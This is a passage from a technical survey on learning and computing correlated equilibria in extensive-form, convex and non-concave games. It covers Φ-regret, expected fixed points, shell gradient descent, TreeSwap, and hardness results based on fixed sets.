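| Stravinsky | Choose Bach | 1/6 |

At the first information set, the mixture moves a third of the probability of stopping to entering, and half of the probability of entering to stopping. These flows balance when $x[\text{Stop}] = 3/5$ and $x[E] = 2/5$. At the second information set, the first trigger adds $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{10}$ to the probability of Stravinsky, and the other two triggers remove $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac23$ of it. These balance when $x[ES] = 3/20$, which leaves $x[EB] = 1/4$. The player should therefore stop with probability 3/5, and choose Bach with probability 5/8 after entering.

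To learn an EFCE, a learner computes the stationary distribution of a Markov chain at each information set, with one state per action, as in Blum and Mansour's algorithm. A learner who only wants an EFCCE can use a simple formula instead. A coarse trigger deviation ignores the recommendation at information set $j$, so the same fraction of probability leaves every action there. When inflow and outflow balance, each action's probability is therefore proportional to its inflow. Farina, Celli and Sandholm conclude that, for learning, EFCCE is closer to NFCCE than to EFCE.

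Self-play speeds up learning in game trees too. *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) reduces each player's trigger regret from order $T^{1/4}$ to order $\log T$, so the average play approaches an EFCE at a rate of $\log T / T$. The method builds on the one for logarithmic swap regret in matrix games. The paper proves that the fixed point's entries are ratios of polynomials of limited degree in the mixture's coefficients, and uses this to show that the fixed point changes slowly when the mixture does.

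Linear deviations take more computation than trigger deviations, but the conversation with a mediator also leads to a faster algorithm for them in game trees. The conversation turns the choice of a linear deviation into a decision problem in which the player chooses between questions and moves, so CFR applies. An earlier algorithm by Farina and Pipis had to solve a quadratic program in every round. In four-player Kuhn poker, a small benchmark game, that algorithm took 5 hours and 25 minutes to reach a linear deviation gap of 0.0007, while the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues took 33 seconds. In a three-player version of Leduc poker, the newer algorithm matched the result of a six-hour run in about two seconds.

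## Allowing richer deviations over large strategy sets

Plans in a game tree are one example of a strategy set that is too large to list but easy to describe. A commuter who passes 30 junctions and chooses between two roads after each has $2^{30}$ routes, about a billion, but 60 numbers, the probabilities of using each road, determine the expected travel time. An investor who divides money among 50 assets, subject to a limit on risk, chooses from a set with a curved boundary, which has infinitely many extreme points. In each case, a strategy is a point $x$ in a compact convex set $X$ of dimension $d$. For now, suppose that the player's utility $\langle x, u\rangle$ is linear in $x$, where $u$ depends on what the other players do.

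The algorithms in this section need only a membership test, a routine that decides whether a given point belongs to $X$, rather than a list of the inequalities that define $X$. If $X is neither too thin nor too large, polynomially many calls to this routine are enough to find, up to a small error, a hyperplane that separates an outside point from $X$ or the best strategy against a given $u$.

### Deviations built from features

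To go beyond linear deviations while keeping Φ manageable, fix a feature map $q$ that turns each strategy into a list of $k$ numbers, and let Φ contain every map from $X$ to itself of the form

$$\phi(x) = M\,q(x),$$

where $M$ is a $d \times k$ matrix. With $q(x) = (1, x)$, these are the linear maps. If $q(x)$ lists all products of up to $\ell$ entries of $x$, they are the polynomials of degree at most $\ell$. In the two-room game, for instance, the player who saw the whole plan won room 1 by playing $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. With the features $(1, x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$, the corresponding row of $M$ is $(0, 1, 1, -2)$.

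The tutorial chapter *Beyond Normal Form* uses the number of features as the measure of complexity. In *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, Zhang and colleagues instead count the entries of $M$ and call the result the dimension of Φ. The two counts differ by a factor of about $d$, which doesn't affect whether an algorithm is polynomial. For $d = 50$ they are

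| Degree | Features | Entries of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,550 |
| 2 | 1,326 | 66,300 |
| 3 | 23,426 | 1,171,300 |
| 5 | 3,478,761 | 173,938,050 |

The number of features grows roughly like $d^{\ell}$ and the dimension like $d^{\ell+1}$, so both are polynomial in $d$ for any fixed degree $\ell$. If the pure strategies are plans with entries 0 and 1, polynomials of degree $d$ can express every map from plans to plans. Raising the degree to $d$ therefore leads from LCE to NFCE, but the number of features can grow to about $2^d$. A finite list of arbitrary maps also fits the definition, because $q(x)$ can list their outputs.

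### Why the standard reduction fails

Gordon and colleagues' reduction requires computing a fixed point of the current deviation and running an external-regret algorithm over Φ. Both steps can be intractable when Φ is rich and the strategy set is large.

The map on $[0,1]$ that sends every point up to 1/2 to 1 and every other point to 0 has no fixed point. It moves every point by at least 1/2, so it has no good approximate fixed point either. Continuous maps have fixed points, but finding one is PPAD-hard in general for nonlinear maps, even low-degree polynomials. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* proves that minimising regret for degree-two deviations is PPAD-hard for a learner who must choose a single point of the cube $[0,1]^d$ in each round.

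An external-regret algorithm over Φ must be able to find the deviation with the highest total utility, at least approximately. This is NP-hard for nonlinear deviations even when $X$ is a cube. The difficulty is already visible in checking whether a polynomial is a valid deviation. Take a graph with $d$ vertices and a number $c$, and consider

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (x_i + x_j - 2x_ix_j) .$$

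If every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, the sum counts the edges between the vertices labelled 0 and those labelled 1. $p$ reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, so it stays between 0 and 1 exactly when no division of the vertices into two groups cuts more than $c$ edges. Deciding this is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

How hard it is to optimise over the linear deviations depends on how we describe $X$. If $X$ consists of the points with $Ax \le b$, then $x \mapsto Mx + c$ maps $X$ into itself when, for every row $a$ of $A$ with bound $\beta$, the largest value of $\langle a, Mx + c\rangle$ on $X$ is at most $\beta$. By linear programming duality, this holds exactly when there is a vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with $\lambda^\top A = a^\top M$ and $\langle\lambda, b\rangle \le \beta - \langle a, c\rangle$. These conditions are linear in $M$, $c$ and $\lambda$, so if $X$ has a short description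 of this form, the set of valid maps has one too. This covers the strategy sets of game trees. But when we have only a membership test for $X$, optimising over the linear deviations can be hard, as Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*.

### Expected fixed points

A learner who may randomise over points of $X$ can avoid computing fixed points. An ε-approximate expected fixed point of $\phi$ is a distribution $\mu$ over $X$ with

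$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\phi(x) - x] \big\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The deviation may move every individual point a long way, provided that it hardly changes their average. This is enough because linear utility depends only on the average. Suppose the external-regret algorithm outputs $\phi^t$ and the learner draws $x^t$ from an expected fixed point of $\phi^t$. For any deviation $\phi$,

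$$\mathbb{E}\langle \phi(x^t) - x^t, u^t\rangle = \mathbb{E}\langle \phi(x^t) - \phi^t(x^t), u^t\rangle + \big\langle \mathbb{E}[\phi^t(x^t) - x^t], u^t\big\rangle .$$

The first term on the right, summed over all rounds, is at most the external regret over Φ. The second is at most $\varepsilon$ per round if $u^t$ has length at most 1, so the learner's Φ-regret is at most the external regret plus $\varepsilon T$.

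To find an expected fixed point, start anywhere in $X$ and keep applying the deviation, so that $x_{j+1} = \phi(x_j)$. Let $\mu$ pick one of the first $K$ points uniformly at random. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\phi(x) - x] = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} (x_{j+1} - x_j) = \frac{x_{K+1} - x_1}{K} ,$$

because all the intermediate points cancel. Two points of $X$ are at most its diameter apart, so $K = \text{diameter}/\varepsilon$ steps, rounded up, are enough. The proof doesn't use continuity.

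For the discontinuous map on $[0,1]$, starting at 0.3 gives the sequence 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The first ten points average 0.53, and their images average 0.5. Starting at 0 gives an exact solution after two steps, the uniform distribution on 0 and 1. The map swaps these two points, so their average stays at 1/2.

The same map shows why the learner has to randomise. Suppose the learner chooses a number $x^t$ deterministically in each round, and an adversary who can predict it sets the utility to $x$ if $x^t \le 1/2$ and to $-x$ otherwise. Applying the map would gain at least 1/2 in every round, so the learner's regret is at least $T/2$. A learner who picks 0 or 1 with equal probability has no expected regret for this map, whatever the utilities.

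Iteration can save time in matrix games as well. In each round of Blum and Mansour's algorithm, the learner can multiply any starting distribution by the matrix about $1/\varepsilon$ times and average the results, instead of solving linear equations. According to *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, the resulting algorithm is the fastest known for computing approximate correlated equilibria at moderate precision.

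Iteration is too slow for very high precision, because an error of $10^{-9}$ on a set of diameter 1 would take a billion steps. Zhang and colleagues reduce the time to a polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with the ellipsoid-against-hope method. If no distribution were an expected fixed point, there would be a direction $y$ in which the deviation moved every point of $X$ backwards. The point of $X$ already furthest back rules out any such $y$, since the deviation cannot move it further back without leaving $X$. The ellipsoid method collects these points for polynomially many directions, and a suitable mixture of them is an approximate expected fixed point. On $[0,1]$ there are only two directions. Points 0 and 1 each rule out one, which leads to the same even mixture as before.

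### Semi-separation

Even with expected fixed points, the learner can't tell which matrices represent valid deviations. Daskalakis and colleagues noticed that it is enough to solve an easier task instead, called semi-separation. Given a map $\phi$ that may send some points of $X$ outside $X$, the learner finds either an approximate expected fixed point of $\phi$ or a point $x$ in $X$ that $\phi$ sends outside $X$.

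The iteration above already does this. If every point of the sequence lies in $X$, the uniform distribution over the sequence is an expected fixed point. If some point falls outside, the one before it is the required $x$. There is then a hyperplane that separates $\phi(x)$ from $X$, with $\langle a, z\rangle \le \beta$ for every $z$ in $X$ but $\langle a, \phi(x)\rangle > \beta$. The inequality

$$\langle a, M q(x)\rangle \le \beta$$

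is linear in the entries of $M$. All valid deviations satisfy it and the current matrix doesn't, so it can serve as a cut.

The map $\phi(x) = 2x$ on $[0,1]$ is not a valid deviation because it sends 1 to 2. If the sequence starts at 0.3, it continues with 0.6 and 1.2, so semi-separation returns 0.6. For maps of the form $Mx + c$, the cut is $0.6M + c \le 1$. If the sequence starts at 0, it stays there, and semi-separation returns 0 as a fixed point without detecting that the map is invalid. This is acceptable because the learner only needs a point to play.

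Daskalakis and colleagues solved semi-separation for linear maps, where they could use actual fixed points. Zhang and colleagues extended this result to arbitrary maps by using expected fixed points.

### Learning with a changing set of deviations

Shell gradient descent, also from Daskalakis and colleagues, uses these cuts to minimise regret. In each round the learner keeps a shell, a convex set of matrices that contains all the valid deviations and possibly many invalid ones. A round has four steps:

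1. Take the previous matrix and move it a small distance in the direction that would have increased utility in the last round.
2. Look for the nearest matrix in the shell that has an approximate expected fixed point. To do so, search balls of growing radius around the new position, using the ellipsoid method with semi-separation at each centre.
3. Whenever the search of a ball fails, add the cuts it produced to the description of the shell.
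4. Play the expected fixed point of the matrix found.

Ordinary gradient descent keeps projecting onto one fixed set. The shells change from round to round, but the usual proof still works because every valid deviation $M^*$ lies in all of them. Projecting a point onto a convex set that contains $M^*$ never takes it further from $M^*$. If $U^t$ is the gradient of the utility with respect to the matrix and $\eta$ is the step size, then, leaving out the small error in the projection,

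$$\lVert M^{t+1} - M^*\rVert^2 \le \lVert M^t - M^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\langle M^* - M^t, U^t\rangle + \eta^2\lVert U^t\rVert^2 .$$

Summing this over $T$ rounds bounds the total regret by $R^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2T/2$, where $R$ is the initial distance to $M^*$ and $G$ bounds the length of $U^t$. With $\eta = R/(G\sqrt{T})$, the bound is $RG\sqrt{T}$. Both $R$ and $G$ are polynomial in the dimension of Φ for well-behaved feature maps, including those for low-degree polynomials.

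For deviations of dimension $k$, Zhang and colleagues obtain an average regret of at most ε after $\text{poly}(d,k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with polynomial time per round. In game trees this improves on the earlier algorithm for polynomial deviations. The number of rounds that algorithm needed had the tree's depth in the exponent, which made it useless for deep, lopsided trees even at degree two.

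The number of rounds has to grow polynomially with $k$, at least when ε is small. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every $k$ there is a decision problem, a Φ of dimension $k$ and an adversary who forces an average regret of at least ε whenever

$$T < \min\big\{\sqrt{k}/4,\; e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^{-1/6})}\big\} .$$

The basic construction makes all but $\sqrt{k}$ actions of a matrix game worthless. The swap maps on the remaining actions have dimension $k$, and known lower bounds for swap regret apply to them. A more elaborate construction achieves the same with a strategy set whose dimension is only a power of $\log k$, so the difficulty comes from the number of features and not from the dimension of the strategy set. The upper and lower bounds agree up to the exponent of $k$, but the gap between them can still be large. When $k$ is a million, the lower bound rules out at most the first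 250 rounds.

### Computing an equilibrium with nested ellipsoids

Someone who knows the whole game can use the same ingredients to compute a Φ-equilibrium directly. The ellipsoid-against-hope method refutes each candidate deviation with a distribution under which it gains nothing. In the version of Zhang and colleagues, a candidate consists of one matrix $M_i$ for each player, and every step runs semi-separation on each matrix. If some $M_i$ sends a point outside the player's strategy set, the resulting cut removes the candidate. Otherwise semi-separation yields an expected fixed point for each player. The players then draw their strategies independently from these distributions, and player $i$'s expected gain is

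$$\big\langle \mathbb{E}[u_i],\; \mathbb{E}[M_i q_i(x_i) - x_i]\big\rangle \approx 0 .$$

The expectation splits this way because $u_i$ depends only on the other players' draws, which are independent of $x_i$. At the end, a convex program mixes the stored distributions. The mixture must withstand every matrix that satisfies the stored cuts, and these matrices include every valid deviation.

Semi-separation can itself use the ellipsoid method, so one ellipsoid computation can run inside another. The total time is polynomial in the number of players, $k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if each player's utility vector can be computed efficiently. Zhang and colleagues did not try to keep the polynomial small, and they list finding practical algorithms that avoid ellipsoids as an open problem. There is also no matching lower bound for computation, because theirs applies only to learning against an adversary.

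### Faster algorithms for linear deviations

For linear deviations, shell gradient descent has a regret bound of at least order $d^4\sqrt{T}$, so guaranteeing an average regret of ε takes on the order of $d^8/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret to order $d\sqrt{T}$, or $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $d = 10$, the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon^2$ falls from 100 million to 100, leaving out constants. The paper's learner does not search for valid deviations or fixed points.

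The regret for not using $\phi(x) = Mx + c$ depends on the history only through the sums of the utilities $u^t_i$ and the products $u^t_i x^t_j$. Let $K^t$ list these utilities and products for round $t$. In this method, the learner also maintains an imaginary history, in which $S^t$ lists the same quantities for an imagined utility vector $\hat u^t$ and a best response to it. No deviation could improve the imaginary history, because every strategy in it is a best response. The real history therefore has low regret if $D^t = \sum_{s \le t}(K^s - S^s)$ stays small.

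To keep it small, the learner solves a zero-sum game in each round. An opponent chooses $u$ to maximise the inner product of $D^{t-1}$ with the list for $(x, u)$, and the learner chooses $x$ to minimise it. The learner plays the optimal $x^t$ and uses the opponent's optimal choice as $\hat u^t$. If $v$ is the value of this game, then

$$\langle D^{t-1}, K^t\rangle \le v \le \langle D^{t-1}, S^t\rangle ,$$

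whatever utilities actually occur. The new difference $K^t - S^t$ thus never points in the same direction as $D^{t-1}$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $D^t$ grows by at most $\lVert K^t - S^t\rVert^2$ per round, so the length grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

To get the factor $d$, the learner must first stretch the coordinates so that the largest ellipsoid inside $X$ is a ball. This is done only once, but it can be slow, and the stated running time excludes it. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee regret below order $d\sqrt{T}$ on every convex set when $T$ is at least of order $d^4$. Their hard example combines a cube with a set whose corners the adversary forces the learner to keep visiting. Each visit labels the round, and a linear deviation can use these labels to choose better points in the cube. In a matrix game with $d$ actions, a learner can achieve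 regret of order $\sqrt{Td\log d}$, so general convex sets are harder even for linear deviations. The learning method extends to nonlinear deviations of polynomial dimension and also protects the learner from manipulation by a strategic opponent.

For self-play in game trees with perfect recall, Pollatos and Marchesi prove that each player's regret for linear deviations can be as low as order $n^2M^4\log T$, where $n$ is the number of players and $M$ is the largest number of complete sequences any player has. Average play therefore approaches an LCE at a rate of $\log T/T$, previously known only for trigger deviations and EFCE. But the constant is large. With two players and $M = 100$, the factor $n^2M^4$ is 400 million, and the bound falls below 1 per round only after about nine billion rounds.

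Pollatos and Marchesi show the benefit of the stronger notion with a signalling game. A student knows whether they are good or bad and sends one of two signals to a professor, who accepts or rejects them. The mediator picks a random signal for each type of student and tells the professor to accept only the good type's signal. A bad student who hears only their own recommendation is accepted half the time, whichever signal they send. With a linear deviation, the student can ask which signal a good student should send and then send it. This raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5, although the trigger regret is zero.

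As in matrix games, the difficulty is that fixed points can be unstable. On $[0,1]$, the map $0.999x$ has the fixed point 0, while $0.999x + 0.001$ has the fixed point 1, so a tiny change in the deviation can move the learner from one end of the set to the other. In game trees, Pollatos and Marchesi use the recursive structure of the strategy set to show that the learner's fixed points move slowly enough. For general polytopes, they mix each deviation with a small weight on a fixed strategy. This stabilises the fixed points but introduces a small error, and the resulting regret grows like $T^{1/3}$.

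### Concave utilities

Many utilities are concave instead of linear. An investor who dislikes risk, for example, prefers the average of two portfolios to a lottery between them. Expected fixed points are not enough for such utilities, because they preserve only the average. Suppose a player choosing from $[0,1]$ picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and has the utility $-(x - \tfrac12)^2$. The constant deviation to 1/2 leaves the average unchanged, so the distribution is an exact expected fixed point of that deviation. But the deviation raises the player's expected utility from −1/4 to 0.

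Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, therefore require that $\phi$ gain at most ε on average for every concave utility with values between 0 and 1. Iterating the deviation still works. If $\mu$ picks one of $K$ successive points at random, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[u(\phi(x)) - u(x)] = \frac{u(x_{K+1}) - u(x_1)}{K} \le \frac{1}{K} .$$

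In the investor's case, the sequence starts at 0, moves to 1/2 and stays there. Gradient descent over matrices also carries over, because $u(Mq(x))$ is a concave function of $M$. A learner can therefore reach regret ε in $\text{poly}(d,k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, as with linear utilities. For a constant number of players, this gives an approximation scheme for Φ-equilibria that runs in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

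The difference from linear utilities appears when ε is exponentially small. Anagnostides and colleagues show that computing a Φ-equilibrium is then at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a contraction, a map $f$ that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most $1-\gamma$, for some $\gamma > 0$. Their game has two players who choose points $x$ and $y$ of the same set, with

$$u_1(x,y) = -\lVert x - y\rVert, \qquad u_2(x,y) = -\lVert y - f(x)\rVert .$$

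Each player's Φ contains only the map $f$. In an ε-Φ-equilibrium, the two players' gains from applying $f$ add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. This sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-y\rVert - \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\big] \ge \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert ,$$

so $x$ and $y$ are on average at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. Player 2's condition then implies that $f$ moves $y$ by at most $\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon/\gamma$ on average. Hence some recommended $y$ is an approximate fixed point of $f$.

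If $\gamma$ is not too small, this is no obstacle, because repeatedly applying $f$ soon leads close to its fixed point. The hard case is when $\gamma$ is exponentially close to 0, so the result is compatible with the approximation scheme. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this case with general notions of distance. Such an algorithm would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. In these games, two players move a token around a graph, and some of the moves are random.

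For ordinary Euclidean distance, by contrast, one can find the fixed point of a contraction in polynomial time. For quadratic utilities and a constant number of players, Anagnostides and colleagues compute Φ-equilibria in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, using three nested ellipsoid computations. The same holds for concave polynomial utilities of any fixed degree. Linear deviations avoid the difficulty because their fixed points are easy to compute. A player at a fixed point gains nothing from the deviation under any utility function, so the algorithms of Daskalakis and colleagues work for all concave utilities.

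In one dimension, Φ does not need to be restricted. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a learner who chooses points in $[0,1]$ and faces convex losses, with every map from the interval to itself allowed as a deviation. The algorithm's expected regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible.

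### Non-concave games

If a neural network computes a player's strategy or utility, the utility is usually not concave. Finding an equilibrium is then intractable even when only constant deviations are allowed, as in a CCE. In a single-player game, a CCE has to achieve nearly the highest possible utility, so finding one means solving an arbitrary global optimisation problem.

Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, show that finite sets of deviations remain manageable. The learner runs multiplicative weights over the list, which gives a probability for each deviation. With a linear utility, the learner could average the deviations into a single map. Here they have to draw one at random each time, so the distribution they need can have about $|\Phi|^{\sqrt{T}}$ points. Fortunately, the learner only has to sample from it:

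1. Start at an arbitrary strategy.
2. Draw a deviation according to the current probabilities, apply it, and repeat this to get a sequence of about $\sqrt{T}$ strategies.
3. Play a strategy chosen uniformly at random from the sequence.

The intermediate utilities cancel as before, so a random deviation from the list gains at most about $1/\sqrt{T}$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the total regret is at most $8\sqrt{T(\log|\Phi| + \log(1/\beta))}$, even if the strategy set is not convex. For a thousand deviations and $\beta = 0.01$, the average regret is therefore at most 0.01 after about seven million rounds, with probability at least 99%.

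One can replace an infinite Φ whose maps change smoothly with a fine finite grid, but the error then falls only like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the time per round is exponential in $d$. When $d = 10$, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes $10^{12}$ times as many rounds.

Cai and colleagues therefore turn to local deviations, which move a strategy by at most a small distance $\delta$. They give efficient algorithms for three infinite families:

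- Take a small step in a fixed direction, and return to the nearest point of the strategy set if the step leaves it.
- Move a small fraction of the way towards a fixed strategy.
- Apply a weighted average of finitely many local deviations.

Ordinary gradient descent is enough for the family of small steps in a fixed direction. These guarantees hold for ε of order $\delta^2$ or larger. Over a distance $\delta$, a smooth utility differs from its linear approximation by at most a multiple of $\delta^2$, so the algorithms can treat it as linear with an error of that size. A guarantee with ε of order $\delta$ would be trivial, because no local deviation can gain more than that. With $\delta = 0.01$ and constants near 1, local deviations could gain up to 0.01, and the algorithms can limit the gain to about 0.0001. Finding a local Nash equilibrium with the same accuracy is PPAD-hard, so allowing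 correlation makes the problem easier. But a player at a local equilibrium may still have much better strategies further away.

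## The cost of full correlated equilibrium in large games

Full correlated equilibrium allows every map from strategies to strategies as a deviation, and a player with $N$ pure strategies has $N^N$ such maps. Blum and Mansour's algorithm covers all of them, but its bound guarantees a swap regret of ε per round only after $4N\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. A player who faces 100 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{100}$ plans, so the bound for a swap regret of 0.1 is more than $10^{34}$ rounds. An efficient method would have to depend on the dimension $d$ of the strategy set instead of on $N$.

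### TreeSwap

Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, found essentially the same algorithm, now called TreeSwap. It uses copies of any algorithm that reduces external regret to ε per round within $M$ rounds.

Suppose one copy keeps the same strategy $x$ for $M$ rounds. During that time a swap can only replace $x$ by one other fixed strategy. A second copy that starts afresh and updates every round will do nearly as well as this replacement. The second copy has swap regret of its own, so a third copy does the same for it on a shorter time scale, and so on. With $M = 10$ and three layers, the schedule is

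| Layer | Changes its strategy | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every round | Every 10 rounds |
| 1 | Every 10 rounds | Every 100 rounds |
| 2 | Every 100 rounds | Never, since the run lasts 1,000 rounds |

In general there are $K$ layers and $T = M^K$ rounds. Layer $k$ updates every $M^k$ rounds, using the average utility over those rounds. In each round the player picks one of the $K$ layers' current strategies uniformly at random.

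The tutorial chapter *TreeSwap* proves that the swap regret per round is at most $\varepsilon + 1/K$ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let $x_k^t$ be the strategy of layer $k$ in round $t$. The average gain from a deviation $\phi$ compares each $\phi(x_k^t)$ with $x_k^t$. We can regroup the terms so that $\phi(x_k^t)$ meets the strategy of the next faster layer:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \langle \phi(x_k^t) - x_{k-1}^t,\, u^t\rangle \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \langle \phi(x_0^t) - x_{K-1}^t,\, u^t\rangle .$$

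While layer $k$ keeps its strategy, $\phi(x_k^t)$ is also constant, and layer $k-1$ completes one run between restarts. That run has low external regret, so the gain is at most ε per round. This bound does not cover the last term, but that term is at most $1/K$, so adding layers makes it small.

If the layers use multiplicative weights, $M$ is about $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$. Taking $K$ close to $1/\varepsilon$ then gives a swap regret of order ε after $(\log N)^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. In a game tree, an efficient algorithm such as CFR can run each layer without listing the plans, and the number of rounds is $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$. For the player with $2^{100}$ plans, the two bounds compare as follows:

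| Swap regret per round | TreeSwap | Blum and Mansour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10^{12}$ rounds, with $K = 3$ | $10^{33}$ rounds |
| 0.1 | $10^{72}$ rounds, with $K = 12$ | $10^{34}$ rounds |

For any fixed ε, TreeSwap runs in polynomial time, and it gave the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for NFCE in game trees. But halving ε roughly squares the number of rounds, so the algorithm is useful only when a large error is acceptable. In *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026) also look for algorithms whose regret depends on $\log N$ instead of $N$, but in the harder setting where the learner gets feedback only about the strategy it played.

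### A lower bound for every learner

Dagan and co-authors also showed that no algorithm can do much better in a matrix game. If $T$ is less than $N/4$, an adversary can force per-round swap regret of order at least $1/\log^5 T$. Their adversary rewards a single action in each round. This construction doesn't work directly in a game tree, where utilities are linear, because a linear function that rewards one plan also partly rewards similar plans.

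Anagnostides and colleagues solve this problem with random plans in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. In their decision problem, the learner picks one of $k$ groups and then answers one of $n$ yes-or-no questions chosen by the environment. A plan therefore consists of a group and $n$ answers. The adversary draws a long list of random plans as targets and uses one in each round. A plan in the target's group earns the share of questions on which it agrees with the target minus the share on which it disagrees. Plans in other groups earn nothing.

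The target plan earns 1. With 10,000 questions, an unrelated random plan agrees with the target on about 5,000, give or take 50, so it earns about 0, give or take 0.01. Exponentially many random plans therefore behave almost like separate actions in a matrix game.

A learner can't aim at a target before it first appears. Within each group, the targets come in a fixed order, and none returns once a later one has appeared. A plan that resembles several targets therefore soon does little better than one aimed at the last of them.

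The resulting bound says that an adversary can keep the expected swap regret per round at ε or more whenever

$$T \le \exp\big(\Omega(\min\{d^{1/14},\, \varepsilon^{-1/6}\})\big).$$

Reducing swap regret to $d^{-3/7}$, for example, takes $\exp(\Omega(d^{1/14}))$ rounds. This bound relies on no unproved assumption and holds for learners with unlimited computing power, even if the adversary fixes its whole sequence in advance. So no algorithm can guarantee swap regret $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The bound is weak for games of realistic size, though, because $d^{1/14}$ is only about 2.7 when $d$ is a million.

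Calibrated forecasting in high dimensions must be slow too, because a player who best-responds to calibrated forecasts has low swap regret. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, Fishelson and co-authors used this connection to derive an exponential lower bound for calibration.

The adversary in this proof has no payoffs of its own, so the bound leaves open whether learners who face only each other could reach a correlated equilibrium quickly. It also doesn't apply to someone who knows the whole game and computes an equilibrium directly.

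### From correlated equilibria to fixed sets

The usual way to show that an equilibrium is hard to compute is to prove PPAD-hardness. This was difficult for correlated equilibrium because earlier techniques do not work when the solutions form a convex set. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues got around this obstacle in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026).

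A fixed set of a map $f$ is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. A fixed point on its own is a fixed set, and so is a cycle. For example, the map $f(x) = 1 - x$ on $[0,1]$ has the fixed point 1/2, and $\{0, 1\}$ is also a fixed set because $f$ swaps 0 and 1. This condition is stricter than the one for an expected fixed point, which has to preserve only the overall average.

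To connect fixed sets with equilibria, take the two-player game from the hardness result for contractions, now on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and with squared distances:

$$u_1(x,y) = -\lVert x - y\rVert^2, \qquad u_2(x,y) = -\lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Player 1 wants to match player 2, who wants to match $f(x)$. In a Nash equilibrium $x = y = f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's best reply to a recommendation $x$ is the average of $y$ given $x$, so $x$ must equal that average. Similarly, every recommended $y$ must equal the average of $f(x)$ given $y$. Each point recommended to player 1 is therefore an average of averages of images under $f$, so these points form a fixed set. If the equilibrium has a deviation gap of ε, the fixed set has an error of at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

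### The several-scales argument

It remains to show that finding a fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point. The proof slows the map down. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha f(x),$$

which has the same fixed points as $f$ but moves every other point less far. With $f(x) = 1-x$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the images of 0 and 1 are 0.1 and 0.9. No average of these is 0 or 1, so the cycle is no longer a fixed set.

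Slowing the map down once isn't always enough. Suppose the centre of a square is a fixed point of $f$, and $f$ pushes other points away from it. Take 12 evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre. The midpoint of each point's two neighbours is 13.4% closer to the centre than the point itself. If $f_\alpha$ moves all 12 points outwards by 15.5%, each point is the midpoint of its neighbours' images. The 12 points are then a fixed set, and they may be far from the fixed point.

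If the same averaging weights, one half on each neighbour, are to work for many values of $\alpha$, the slowed map must move the points outwards by 15.5% of the circle's radius for each value. So $f$ itself must move them by $15.5\%/\alpha$ of the radius. At $\alpha = 0.01$ this is 15.5 times the radius, which fits inside the square only if the circle is small. As $\alpha$ decreases, the circle must shrink towards the fixed point.

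Anagnostides and colleagues impose this requirement by applying $f_{\alpha_1}, \dots, f_{\alpha_r}$ to $r$ separate copies of the cube at once. A fixed set of the combined map gives a fixed set at every scale, always with the same weights. These weights define a Markov chain on the points, and two facts about it lead to an approximate fixed point of $f$:

- Under the chain's stationary distribution, the points and their images under $f_\alpha$ have the same average. The displacements $f(x) - x$ therefore average to zero.
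- If $\alpha$ is small enough, each point is almost an average of others in the set, so points that the chain connects must nearly coincide. Since $f$ is continuous, their displacements are nearly equal.

Nearly equal displacements that average to zero must all be small.

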